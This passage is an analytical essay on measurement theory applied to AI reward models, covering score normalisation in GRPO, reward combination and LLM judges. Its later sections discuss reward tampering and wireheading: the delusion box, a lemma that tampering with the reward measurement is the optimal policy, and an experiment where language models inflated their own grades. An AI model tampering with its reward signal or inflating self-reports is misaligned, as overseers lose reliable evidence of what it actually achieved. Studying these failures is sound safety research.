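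Some of the training responses are also labelled "good", "normal" or "bad". These labels apply across prompts, so they provide the shared reference points that comparisons lack. The new models were 2.9–7.4% more accurate than earlier ones, but adding the labels changed their average benchmark results by only −0.3 to +0.7 points. This small effect is expected, because most benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, where a shared reference point makes no difference. The labels should matter more for deciding whether a response is good enough to accept. They still don't show whether the step from bad to normal is as large as the step from normal to good, so averaging the ratings would assume equal steps, which training avoided.

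### Which uses survive which changes

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which generates *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This method needs only the order of the scores.

Training the language model usually depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. A common method maximises the average score minus a penalty γ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/γ), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels out in the rescaling, but changing the gaps between scores changes the probabilities.

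*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular alternative, generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. These standardised scores determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

The next table compares the three methods on three responses that start out equally likely, with γ equal to 1.

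| Scores | Best-of-n keeps | Probabilities after KL-regularised training | Standardised scores in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | The third | 9%, 24%, 67% | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 10 | The third | 0.005%, 0.012%, 99.98% | −0.67, −0.48, 1.15 |
| 0, 10, 20 | The third | Almost 0%, 0.005%, 99.995% | −1, 0, 1 |

GRPO treats the first and last rows identically, although the gaps in the last row are ten times as large. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in *GDPO* with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Total scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all become −0.71 and 0.71. A prompt whose responses differ only in a comma can therefore change the model as much as one whose responses differ in whether they recommend a lethal dose. This loses information about importance if the scores measured it in a common unit, but Bradley–Terry scores measure only how consistently one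 response is preferred to another.

Some versions of GRPO, including the one used for DeepSeek-v3.2, subtract the mean but skip the division, which keeps the unit. The table below shows which changes to the scores leave each use unaffected. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows how a separate constant for each prompt affects selecting responses and comparing models, and the other entries follow from the formulas.

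| Use of the scores | Add a separate constant for each prompt | Multiply all scores by one positive number | Multiply by a separate positive number for each prompt | Apply one increasing function to all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| KL-regularised training | Unaffected | Unaffected if γ grows by the same factor | Can change | Can change |
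| GRPO | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can change |
| GRPO without the division | Unaffected | Only the size of the updates changes | Can change | Can change |
| Ranking models by mean score on the same prompts | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can change | Can change |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses across prompts | Can change | Unaffected | Can change | Unaffected |
| Accepting responses above a threshold | Can change | Unaffected if the threshold changes too | Can change | Unaffected if the threshold changes too |

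Even a use that depends only on the gaps between scores can give those gaps too much influence. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Most people would hardly notice the difference, but the scores differ by 2.3, so KL-regularised training with γ equal to 1 multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten.

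They replace the score with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference, which reduces the factor of ten to 1.01. Subtracting the reference's score first removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt, which would otherwise distort the result. In their experiments, training on the new scores gave better responses than training on the raw ones at the same divergence from the original model. The trained models also relied less on tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional. Neither the subtraction nor the logarithm helped on its own. The new scores have a clear meaning, but they don't distinguish a response with a typo from one with dangerous advice if both lose to the reference equally often.

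### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add the scores. The unit of each score depends on how consistently raters choose between responses, so the sum makes a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody chose. Suppose 80% of raters find response *a* more helpful than *b*, and 90% find *b* more harmless. Then *a* leads by 1.4 on helpfulness and *b* leads by 2.2 on harmlessness, so *b* has the higher total. If more careful raters preferred *a* for helpfulness 95% of the time, its lead would be 2.9 and *a* would have the higher total, even though neither response had changed.

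Wang and colleagues add their transformed scores instead. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats both references. In one of their examples, one response beats each reference 90% of the time, while another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. The two responses have equal raw totals, but their probabilities of beating both references are 81% and 45%. In experiments, this method produced more responses above the original model's median on both properties than the best weighted sum of raw scores did. The test and the method both favor balance, so a developer willing to give up some helpfulness for a large gain in safety might judge the results differently.

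Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO combines several rewards, the one with the largest spread dominates the training signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, they trained a model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese altogether, with one English output scoring 0.99 for readability.

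They solve this by standardising each reward within the group before adding them, which gives unrelated rewards equal influence. The order of the responses then doesn't depend on each reward's zero or unit, and they prove that ordinary GRPO lacks this property. In the same translation task, an independent model judge preferred the new method's output to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and preferred ordinary GRPO's output to the original model's 35.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose a similar method and report better results than GRPO in tool use, mathematics and programming. *CorrGRPO* (2026) normalises using the correlations between rewards, also to stop large-scale rewards from dominating.

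The new trade-off doesn't depend on the original units, but it may still be wrong, because the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness depends on what other responses the model happened to write. Suppose response *a* scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and *b* scores 0 and 1. If these are the only two responses in the group, they tie. If a third response scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the spread in helpfulness grows. The advantage of *a* in helpfulness shrinks to 0.18 standard deviations, while the advantage of *b* in harmlessness becomes 1.73, so *b* is now better than *a*. If the third response had scored 0 and 10 instead, *a* would have been better.

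Weights don't always fix this either. Liu and colleagues found that a model may focus on the easier objective even when the harder one has a larger weight. They recommend awarding the easier reward only when the more important one reaches a threshold. Like ranking the objectives, this avoids an exchange rate, but a threshold on a Bradley–Terry score requires the scores to have a common zero across prompts.

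### Pooling raters and grades

Raters can also differ in their units. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses the fitting of one reward model to the choices of people with different tastes. The usual fit implicitly reweights those tastes, giving too little weight to tastes that vary little. Its proposed estimator recovers the order of responses by average utility if the differences between people are symmetric. But averaging utilities assumes that one person's unit equals another's, which no individual's choices can establish.

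Many developers now ask language models to grade responses from 1 to 10 and then average the grades. As with the marks on the thermoscope, usually nobody has checked that the steps between grades are equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reviews the case against this practice in human–computer interaction research, including Liddell and Kruschke's argument that averaging several ordinal answers doesn't produce an interval scale. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the practice can reverse the estimated order of effects, and that more data can't correct the mistake.

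Differences in strictness between judges cause further errors. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had 34 language models grade online comments for qualities such as insult and violence, and the more capable models tended to be stricter (a correlation of 0.52). If a developer switches to a more capable judge between two evaluations, a change in the average score may come from the judge rather than the systems being evaluated. If the same judges grade every system's responses, a constant difference in strictness cancels out.

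*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends the *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates these effects separately. It models the odds of receiving grade *k* instead of the grade just below it:

log odds = ability − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater − threshold for grade *k*

The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so we can estimate the size of each step from the data. If the model fits, the resulting scale is more defensible than the raw grades. But its unit is again log odds, so it measures how reliably one system earns better grades than another, which may differ from how much the system's answers matter to anyone.

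Changing the range of the grades doesn't ensure that the steps between them are equal. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three ranges and found that model judges agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5. That is a good reason to use the scale, but the steps can be unequal even when agreement is high. Coarse grades also produce ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found ties in 67% of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and using them to choose among four responses achieved 21% of the possible improvement. In a separate test with two responses, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%.

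### When a meaningless average still works

Landesberg's judge was better at identifying which prompts had good answers than at choosing among the answers. Reward models' scores can also identify such prompts, even when the training objective doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. Comparisons within prompts don't determine this selection, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would leave those comparisons unchanged but change which responses are kept. Yet the selected responses had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

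They then removed the supposedly arbitrary part by subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. Selection became worse for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, about as much as any of the three trained on ratings, or more. A likely explanation is that a reward model uses the same features for every prompt, so each prompt's constant isn't random, even though any constant would fit the comparison data. For example, if the model learns from comparisons that vague answers are bad, it will give low scores to all the answers to a prompt that attracts vague ones.

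Ratings can improve these constants further. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. With the larger of two base models, adding the target raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The model trained without it was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on a standard benchmark even though it selected worse responses.

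An unjustified unit can be harmless too. In 353 of the 401 cases in Whitfill and Slocum's test, the methods with and without stated amounts selected the same model. The average usually ranks the models correctly if one model is better on nearly every prompt, or if the errors in the units are unrelated to which model is ahead. It is most likely to fail when one model wins many trivial comparisons and loses a few important ones.

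Such success is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of their prompts. The same threshold kept 26–35% of the responses to the other half, but 46–60% for five of the six models on another data set, where human ratings hardly differed between prompts on average.

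## Does a scale determine what its numbers are about?

With measurement theory, we can work out whether a set of numbers has a fixed unit, whether it has a natural zero and which of its averages make sense. We can do this without knowing what the numbers are about. Suppose a technician checks the vaccine store four times, and before the last check the controller chills the probe and lets the vaccine warm up. The temperatures below are invented.

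| Occasion | Vaccine (°C) | Probe (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |

We can order the occasions by how warm the vaccine was or by how warm the probe was. For the first three occasions, the two orders are the same, and so are the comparisons of differences, since in both columns the temperature rises more from the first occasion to the second than from the second to the third. Any numbers that represent one set of relations therefore represent the other. The same would be true if the probe were always one degree colder than the vaccine, because adding a constant is an admissible transformation of an interval scale.

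The two orders differ on the fourth occasion, which is the warmest for the vaccine but ties with the second for the probe. Both orders still satisfy the axioms for an order, so each has its own scale. A designer can learn from more data that there are two scales, but still has to specify which one the objective uses.

The same is true of representation theorems in general. *The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* describes the domain of such a theorem, the things that receive numbers, only as a structure that satisfies axioms about the attribute. Suppose two structures A and B are isomorphic, so that a function h pairs each member of A with one member of B and preserves all the relations. If f is a scale for B, then assigning the number f(h(a)) to each member *a* of A gives a scale for A. Isomorphic structures therefore have the same scales, whatever they consist of. Luce and Suppes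 describe such structures as the same "from the standpoint of their basic concepts".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on measurement lists four views about what the members of an empirical structure are: concrete objects, observations of those objects, abstract representations of them, or universal properties. The mathematics is the same on all four views, so it doesn't determine whether the numbers are about vials of vaccine, as a state-based objective requires, or about somebody's observations of the vials, as in a reading-based objective.

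Scientific models have the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil, so structure alone can't identify which of them a model represents. That has to depend on what the model's users intend it to represent.

The same article gives a reason not to let structure determine what a model represents. If a model represented only what it matched, one that matched its target badly couldn't be a bad representation of it, because it wouldn't represent it at all. On the fourth occasion, the readings no longer match the vaccine, but they match the probe perfectly. If matching determined what readings are about, these would be accurate readings of the probe, and chilling the probe would have caused no error. We can call the readings wrong only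 if we have already decided that they are supposed to be about the vaccine.

Learned scores are ambiguous in this way too. The Rasch model, a simpler relative of the many-facet model for graders, can fit people's answers to an English comprehension questionnaire, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a good fit doesn't determine what the questionnaire measures. Similarly, if the more helpful response was also the more confident one in every training comparison, the same scores would fit equally well whether we called them helpfulness or confidence.

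### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that structure is all we can know about the parts of the world that nobody perceives. When we hear notes of different pitches, for instance, we can infer that their causes form a series, but not what the causes are like in themselves. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

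Newman explains structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. We draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line if those two people know each other. The drawing and the group then have the same structure, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

Suppose all we know about a collection of things is that *some* relation gives it the structure of this drawing. If there are as many things as dots, such a relation always exists, because we can pair the things with the dots however we like and count two things as related whenever a line joins their dots. So we know only how many things there are.

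The construction works just as well for temperature. We can pair each of four objects on a table, a key, a coin, a stamp and a spoon, with one of the four occasions, and call one object "warmer" than another if the vaccine was warmer on the occasion paired with it. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 12 are then a scale for the objects. If we know only that an objective's numbers represent some relation among some things, we can't rule out that they are about the objects on the table.

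Excluding artificial relations of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Newman considers a rule against "fictitious" relations, which we can define only by listing the pairs they connect. Suppose four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and we define a relation by listing the pairs that connect *a* to each of the others. The rule would exclude this relation but allow "has a name from a different alphabet", which connects exactly the same pairs. Once the objects have names, we can find an allowed relation like this for any structure.

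To keep only "important" relations, the defender would have to distinguish them from trivial relations that connect the same things. We can't do that if all we know about relations is which things they connect. The defender would then have to treat importance as a basic feature of the world that nobody can analyse, which Newman considers absurd. Newman concludes that a claim about structure can be informative only if we understand at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

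*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that the objection extends to every causal theory of perception. A related worry applies to instruments. A reading, like a human label, has a whole chain of causes, so saying that it is about its cause doesn't identify which one.

### Naming the relation first

Measurement theorists have a good reply to Newman. They base the claim that rods have lengths on a particular relation, such as one rod reaching at least as far as another, rather than on the existence of some relation or other with the right structure. The relation they name might not satisfy the axioms, so we learn something about the rods if it does.

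The reply succeeds, but it depends on a choice made before the theorem applies. The philosopher Wolff quotes a definition from *Foundations of Measurement* in which measurement is the construction of scales from empirical structures "of interest", and somebody has to decide which structures those are. For the vaccine, we could choose the relation "when vial *a* touches vial *b*, no heat flows from *b* to *a*." We know that this sentence is about vials because we understand the word "vial", and the theorem adds only that suitable numbers exist.

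Naming the right relation is harder when the observer is an artificial agent. A person can lay two rods side by side or pick up a vial, but a controller whose only input is the probe's output can compare only readings. If we build the empirical structure from relations the controller can observe, the relation we name will be "this reading is at least as high as that one," and the resulting scale will be a scale of readings, however flawless it may be. This is an inference about agents, not a theorem of measurement theory, but it suggests that the theory's usual requirement of observable relations can favour a reading-based objective, depending on who the observer is.

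### Linking a quantity to a procedure

*Coordination* is philosophers' term for linking a theoretical quantity, such as temperature, to procedures that determine its value. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) explains that coordination seems circular. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but checking that a method is reliable requires knowing how mass relates to force and motion, which is part of the theory.

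The problem of coordination is usually about which quantity a procedure measures. In the vaccine store, we also have to ask which thing has that quantity, because the vaccine and the chilled probe both have temperatures in the same sense. An objective therefore has to specify both a quantity and the thing that has it. Philosophers have responded to the problem of coordination in four main ways, which have different consequences for the vaccine.

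The most direct response is operationalism, proposed by the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, which defines a quantity as the result of the procedure used to measure it. Length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are then strictly two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman allowed them to share a name as long as their values agree within experimental error.

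If the vaccine's temperature is defined as whatever the probe shows, it is 5 °C on the fourth occasion, even though the vials would spoil. A reading-based objective is then correct by definition, and tampering can never produce a false value. Tal lists this automatic reliability among the problems that led most philosophers to avoid operationalism.

An operationalist could define the procedure more carefully, requiring that the probe has been touching a vial and that nobody has cooled the probe separately. Chilling the probe would then violate the procedure, so the reading would not count as a temperature. But these conditions are about the world, and the same reading can occur whether or not they are met. A reward that depends only on the reading would be the same in both cases.

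Bridgman's distinction is more useful as a warning. He urged scientists to check by experiment whether different procedures still agree whenever they extend a concept to new conditions. If a designer had labelled the table's two columns "temperature-1" and "temperature-2", they would have had a reason to check again whether the two agreed before giving the controller a way to chill the probe.

Conventionalists hold that people settle part of the link between a scale's numbers and a quantity by agreement, but they don't reduce the quantity to one procedure. In 1896 Ernst Mach observed that thermometer fluids expand at different rates that aren't proportional to each other. He thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly with temperature, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid.

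The choice of thermometer fluid affects an objective's numbers but not its target. Suppose a thermometer with one fluid reads 8 when a thermometer with another reads 9. The designer can set the vaccine's upper temperature limit at 8 on the first or 9 on the second, and the same vials will be within the limit.

Hans Reichenbach gave "a measuring rod retains its length when transported" as an example of a convention. No experiment can test this sentence, because a force that distorted every object equally would be undetectable. Reichenbach therefore treated it as a rule for using the concept of equal length, neither true nor false. His reason doesn't justify a designer in adopting the rule that the probe and the vaccine always have the same temperature, because a second thermometer could detect the difference if the probe were chilled and the vaccine were not. Once a convention has settled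 what "8 °C" means, whether the vaccine is at 8 °C is a matter of fact.

Realists hold that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, and that measurements estimate those values. On the fourth occasion, the vaccine is at 12 °C, so the reading of 5 °C underestimates its temperature by 7 °C. Realists argue that scientists' efforts to reduce error would be hard to understand without real values to get closer to. A state-based objective needs a similar assumption about the part of the world it concerns.

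But the probe's temperature is just as real as the vaccine's, so realism doesn't determine which one is the target. Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer interpret the axioms of measurement as describing magnitudes themselves, such as the property of being five metres long. On their view, a statement that one thing is twice as big as another is primarily about the two sizes and only secondarily about the things, so choosing the right object is even more clearly a separate step.

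The psychologist Denny Borsboom adds a causal condition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. In normal conditions, the probe is valid for the temperature of the vaccine, but chilling the probe disrupts that causal link. The probe is also valid for its own temperature, which still affects its readings when it is chilled. We can use Borsboom's definition to check whether an instrument measures the attribute we have in mind, but we have to specify the attribute ourselves.

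Realism is also the basis of a 2026 proposal to treat AI alignment as a measurement problem. According to it, conscious beings really pursue *valence*, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Hunger and the taste of sugar guided our ancestors towards survival by affecting valence. If valence is a physical quantity like temperature, designers can build better and better instruments for it instead of writing down everything people value. Those instruments would keep working in situations nobody foresaw.

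The proposal depends on valence being such a quantity, but leaves open whether it is. It also depends on the premise that an AI system ought to promote valence, which no instrument could establish. Even if both premises are true, realism doesn't prevent tampering, since the controller can still chill the probe even though temperature is a physical quantity too.

Coherentists such as Bas van Fraassen and Hasok Chang argue that scientists improve the concept of a quantity and the instruments for measuring it together, without a starting point independent of both. For example, a rough idea of hot and cold is enough to build a crude instrument. That instrument helps scientists correct the idea, and the corrected idea helps them build a better instrument. On this view, coordination succeeds when theory and instruments fit together better than before.

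On this view, the probe's output is about the vaccine because it fits with what people know about heat, with how the staff place and check the probe, and with tests of whether the vaccine still works, rather than because of any single definition. If the staff discovered that the probe had been colder than the vials, they would reinterpret its readings. A reward function computed from the probe holds one part of this practice constant, so the controller would keep earning reward for readings of 5 °C until someone rewrote the rule.

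A method can also produce coherent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. *Success Without Measure* (Devereaux, 2026) discusses methods that score historical texts to measure the psychological attributes of people in the past. The operations that make the texts scoreable also limit the evidence for judging the scores, so such a method can perform well by its own standards without measuring those attributes. Devereaux calls this *endogenous validation*. Reward models run a similar risk when developers test them only on more ratings of the same kind. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy in both the training and test data, the model's scores will pass the test and still be wrong about accuracy.

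Chang concludes that truth as correspondence to reality is beyond our reach. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the circular history of measurement but not this conclusion. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin observed the random motion of small particles in a fluid, while Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on drops of oil. Their methods relied on different theoretical assumptions but gave similar values. Precision rose from two or three significant figures in early measurements to at least nine by 2014.

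Isaac argues that physicists couldn't have made repeated measurements converge by redrawing their concepts. They can decide whether Pluto counts as a planet, but they can't decide the distance between two numbers, which is fixed before anyone uses them to record a result. The measurements can converge only if the world is stable enough at the point where physicists probe it.

This is a strong argument that good measurements track something in the world. But Isaac describes that something as a set of fixed points and holds that the pattern of distances between them characterises them completely, whatever later theories imply about their nature. Newman's objection applies to any such pattern taken alone, since any large enough collection of things has some relation that fits it. Isaac can reply, as the measurement theorists do, by naming the procedures that found the points. But then the procedures,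 rather than the pattern, link the numbers to boiling water or to vaccine.

Physical quantities may be the easy case. Tal doubts that the same gradual process can settle what a questionnaire about well-being measures, and cites Anna Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations matter there as much as stable results. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness are more like such questionnaires than like thermometers, because deciding what counts as harm is partly an ethical judgment.

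### Error, calibration and the limits of the theory

Tal criticises the representational theory for neglecting the practical side of measurement. Its proponents equated measurement with assigning numbers or constructing scales and paid little attention to accuracy, error and calibration. In 1979 Roberts wrote that measurement theorists are "not interested in a measuring apparatus" or in how it interacts with the objects it measures.

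Error makes the axioms hard to apply. Someone who compares rods by eye may see no difference between *a* and *b*, and none between *b* and *c*, but still see that *a* is longer than *c*. These judgments violate the weak-order axiom, although each rod may have a definite length.

Tal and other recent philosophers distinguish between an instrument's *indication*, such as the digits on a display, and the measurement's *outcome*, which is a claim about the object. We need a model of the object, the instrument and their surroundings to infer the outcome from the indication, and the same indication can lead to different outcomes under different models.

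The probe gives the same indication on the second and fourth occasions. On the second, we can reasonably model the probe and the vaccine as being at the same temperature, so the outcome might be "the vaccine is at 5 °C, give or take half a degree." On the fourth, the controller has just chilled the probe, and under a good model that includes this, the same indication supports hardly any conclusion about the vaccine. An objective defined over readings assigns both occasions the same value.

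Rizza agrees that calibration and error are not part of the mathematics, but denies that this is a defect. Rizza sees measurement theory as a collection of mathematical tools for particular problems, not a complete theory of measurement, and thinks critics have been misled partly by its authors' remarks about "foundations". In psychology, researchers can use it to design and test scales based on people's responses. In physics, it is more useful for theory than for laboratory work. For example, Luce showed in 1959 that, roughly, if changing the unit of one quantity always amounts to changing the unit of another that depends on it, a power law y = rxˢ must connect the two.

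Vessonen's *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* defends a similar division of labour in the social sciences. It argues that the representational theory and psychometrics, the field that develops and validates psychological tests, are both partial approaches that deal with different aspects of measurement, so researchers can accept both without contradiction.

Rizza's defence is convincing as an account of what the theory is for, and a theorem about scales shouldn't be faulted for failing to calibrate a probe. But Rizza also concedes the point that matters most for the vaccine, agreeing with Tal that the mathematics of scales doesn't cover whether the probe's output carries any information about the vials. That depends on how the probe, the vials and the controller interact.

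## What goes wrong when the agent can influence the instrument?

A probe can measure the vaccine's temperature despite a constant error, but not if the error depends on the controller's actions. In the four checks of the vaccine store, the reading was lower for vaccine at 12 °C with the probe chilled than for vaccine at 6 °C with the probe left alone, so the readings did not measure the vaccine's temperature even on an ordinal scale.

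Readings can serve as a scale only for situations in which the instrument preserves the relevant relations among states. Engineers can check this for the situations that arise in testing, but every new action by the agent adds situations in which the instrument may not preserve those relations. Measurement theorists start from a fixed set of things to measure, so applying this condition to an agent that can enlarge the set is an inference from their work.

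A reading-based objective makes the problem worse because it favours situations in which the readings are better than the actual state warrants. The reading-based controller therefore chills the probe, which gives an in-range reading with probability 0.99, rather than cool the store, which gives one with probability 0.95.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that if an agent can change its readings only through the state, then an agent that gains control over its readings must have gained control over relevant states or acquired a finer instrument. This conclusion does not follow if the agent can write its readings directly.

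### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The environment produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the environment with a program for d. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

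A reinforcement learning agent can program the box to output a constant reward of 1, the maximum. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if a box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, because it pays 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. The first amount is larger than the second whenever

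p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent uses the box once p exceeds about 0.67. If r̄ is 0.95, as for a controller that cools the store, p must exceed about 0.952. An agent that already does well must be more confident that the box exists, but the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is below 1. The calculation favours honest behaviour because it assumes that when there is no box, honest behaviour earns the maximum and trying to use a box earns nothing.

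Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about other idealised agents. An agent whose goal depends only on its observations can program the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations can use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly, because a box that hides the environment stops it from learning more.

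The goal-seeking and predicting agents blind themselves to the world, but the reinforcement learner can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact. A controller could therefore have accurate information that the vaccine is spoiling and still receive full reward. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified case in which the environment can alter the agent's program. They argue that the reinforcement learner's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its program intact, because the box supplies full reward for as long as that program runs.

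These arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2011) makes the same reservation in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment instead. One gap is that the argument assumes the agent has explored enough to raise p as high as necessary, which an agent that settles early on a satisfactory routine may never do.

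*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the idea to the reward alone. Each state s has a true utility u*(s), but the agent receives d(u*(s)), where the function d is itself part of the state. If the agent alters its sensor so that it always reports 1, d returns 1 for every utility. If d were the same function αu + β in every state, with α positive, it would be harmless for a single choice, because it would only change the unit and zero of an interval scale. A constant d assigns every state the same number, so it preserves no preferences. When d differs between states, an agent that compares their rewards is comparing numbers from different scales.

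*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later called for experiments in which something like a delusion box arises naturally from the environment. It suggested, for example, a physics simulation detailed enough that an agent could distort what it sees by altering the light waves around it.

### When tampering is the best policy

Africa and Ting prove a result about *wireheading*, their term for manipulating the measurement of reward. The name comes from rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode. Their lemma concerns decision processes in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on observations, and it makes three assumptions:

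- One tampering action has an expected reward of 1, whatever the state.
- Every task-focused action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

An agent that always tampers earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. No policy can earn more. An agent that takes one task-focused action and then acts optimally earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), always tampering earns at least 1 − r_task more.

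The discount cancels because this comparison covers a single step, after which the agent may go back to tampering. An agent that worked on the task forever would give up at least (1 − r_task)/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward, which is 5 when r_task is 0.95 and γ is 0.99. The total advantage of tampering therefore grows as γ gets closer to 1.

Chilling the probe doesn't quite satisfy the first assumption, because 1% of the time it doesn't produce an in-range reading. But if no action can get more than 0.99 in any state, the same steps show that chilling is better than cooling by 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04.

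The lemma's strong assumptions exclude tampering that incurs a penalty, works only in some places or risks a shutdown. The intended reward also doesn't appear in the proof, so the lemma doesn't show that tampering does harm. If a store kept its vaccine safe without the agent's help, chilling the probe could be the best policy and not affect the vaccine.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. In two of the three conditions, a model gave an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1.

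| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? | Average grade minus average accuracy, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Film reviews showed a smaller gap, with grades exceeding accuracy by about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes the sure reward from a high grade more attractive early in training. Tampering didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

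In the honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward, grades for arithmetic and film reviews were barely inflated. Grades for summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence.

That last figure is hard to interpret. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary's. A good summary in different words can have a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives itself 0.7 when ROUGE gives 0.2 hasn't necessarily misjudged its work. The difference between the honest and self-graded conditions is better evidence, because both compare the same two kinds of score. By that comparison, control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92, including any loss of accuracy.

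The experiment confirms that training can lead a model to exploit a channel it controls completely, but here the model only had to write a high number. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. Even if the grade were separated from the reward, a model that understood its situation might still inflate its grades, for instance to influence whether its developer deploys it.

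### Changing the reward function or its input

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) classify tampering by which part of the reward process the agent changes. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into a number, as when a vaccine controller edits its program so that any reading earns 1. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the rule alone and changes how the information the rule receives relates to the world, as when the controller chills the probe.

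Their example of the first kind is a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

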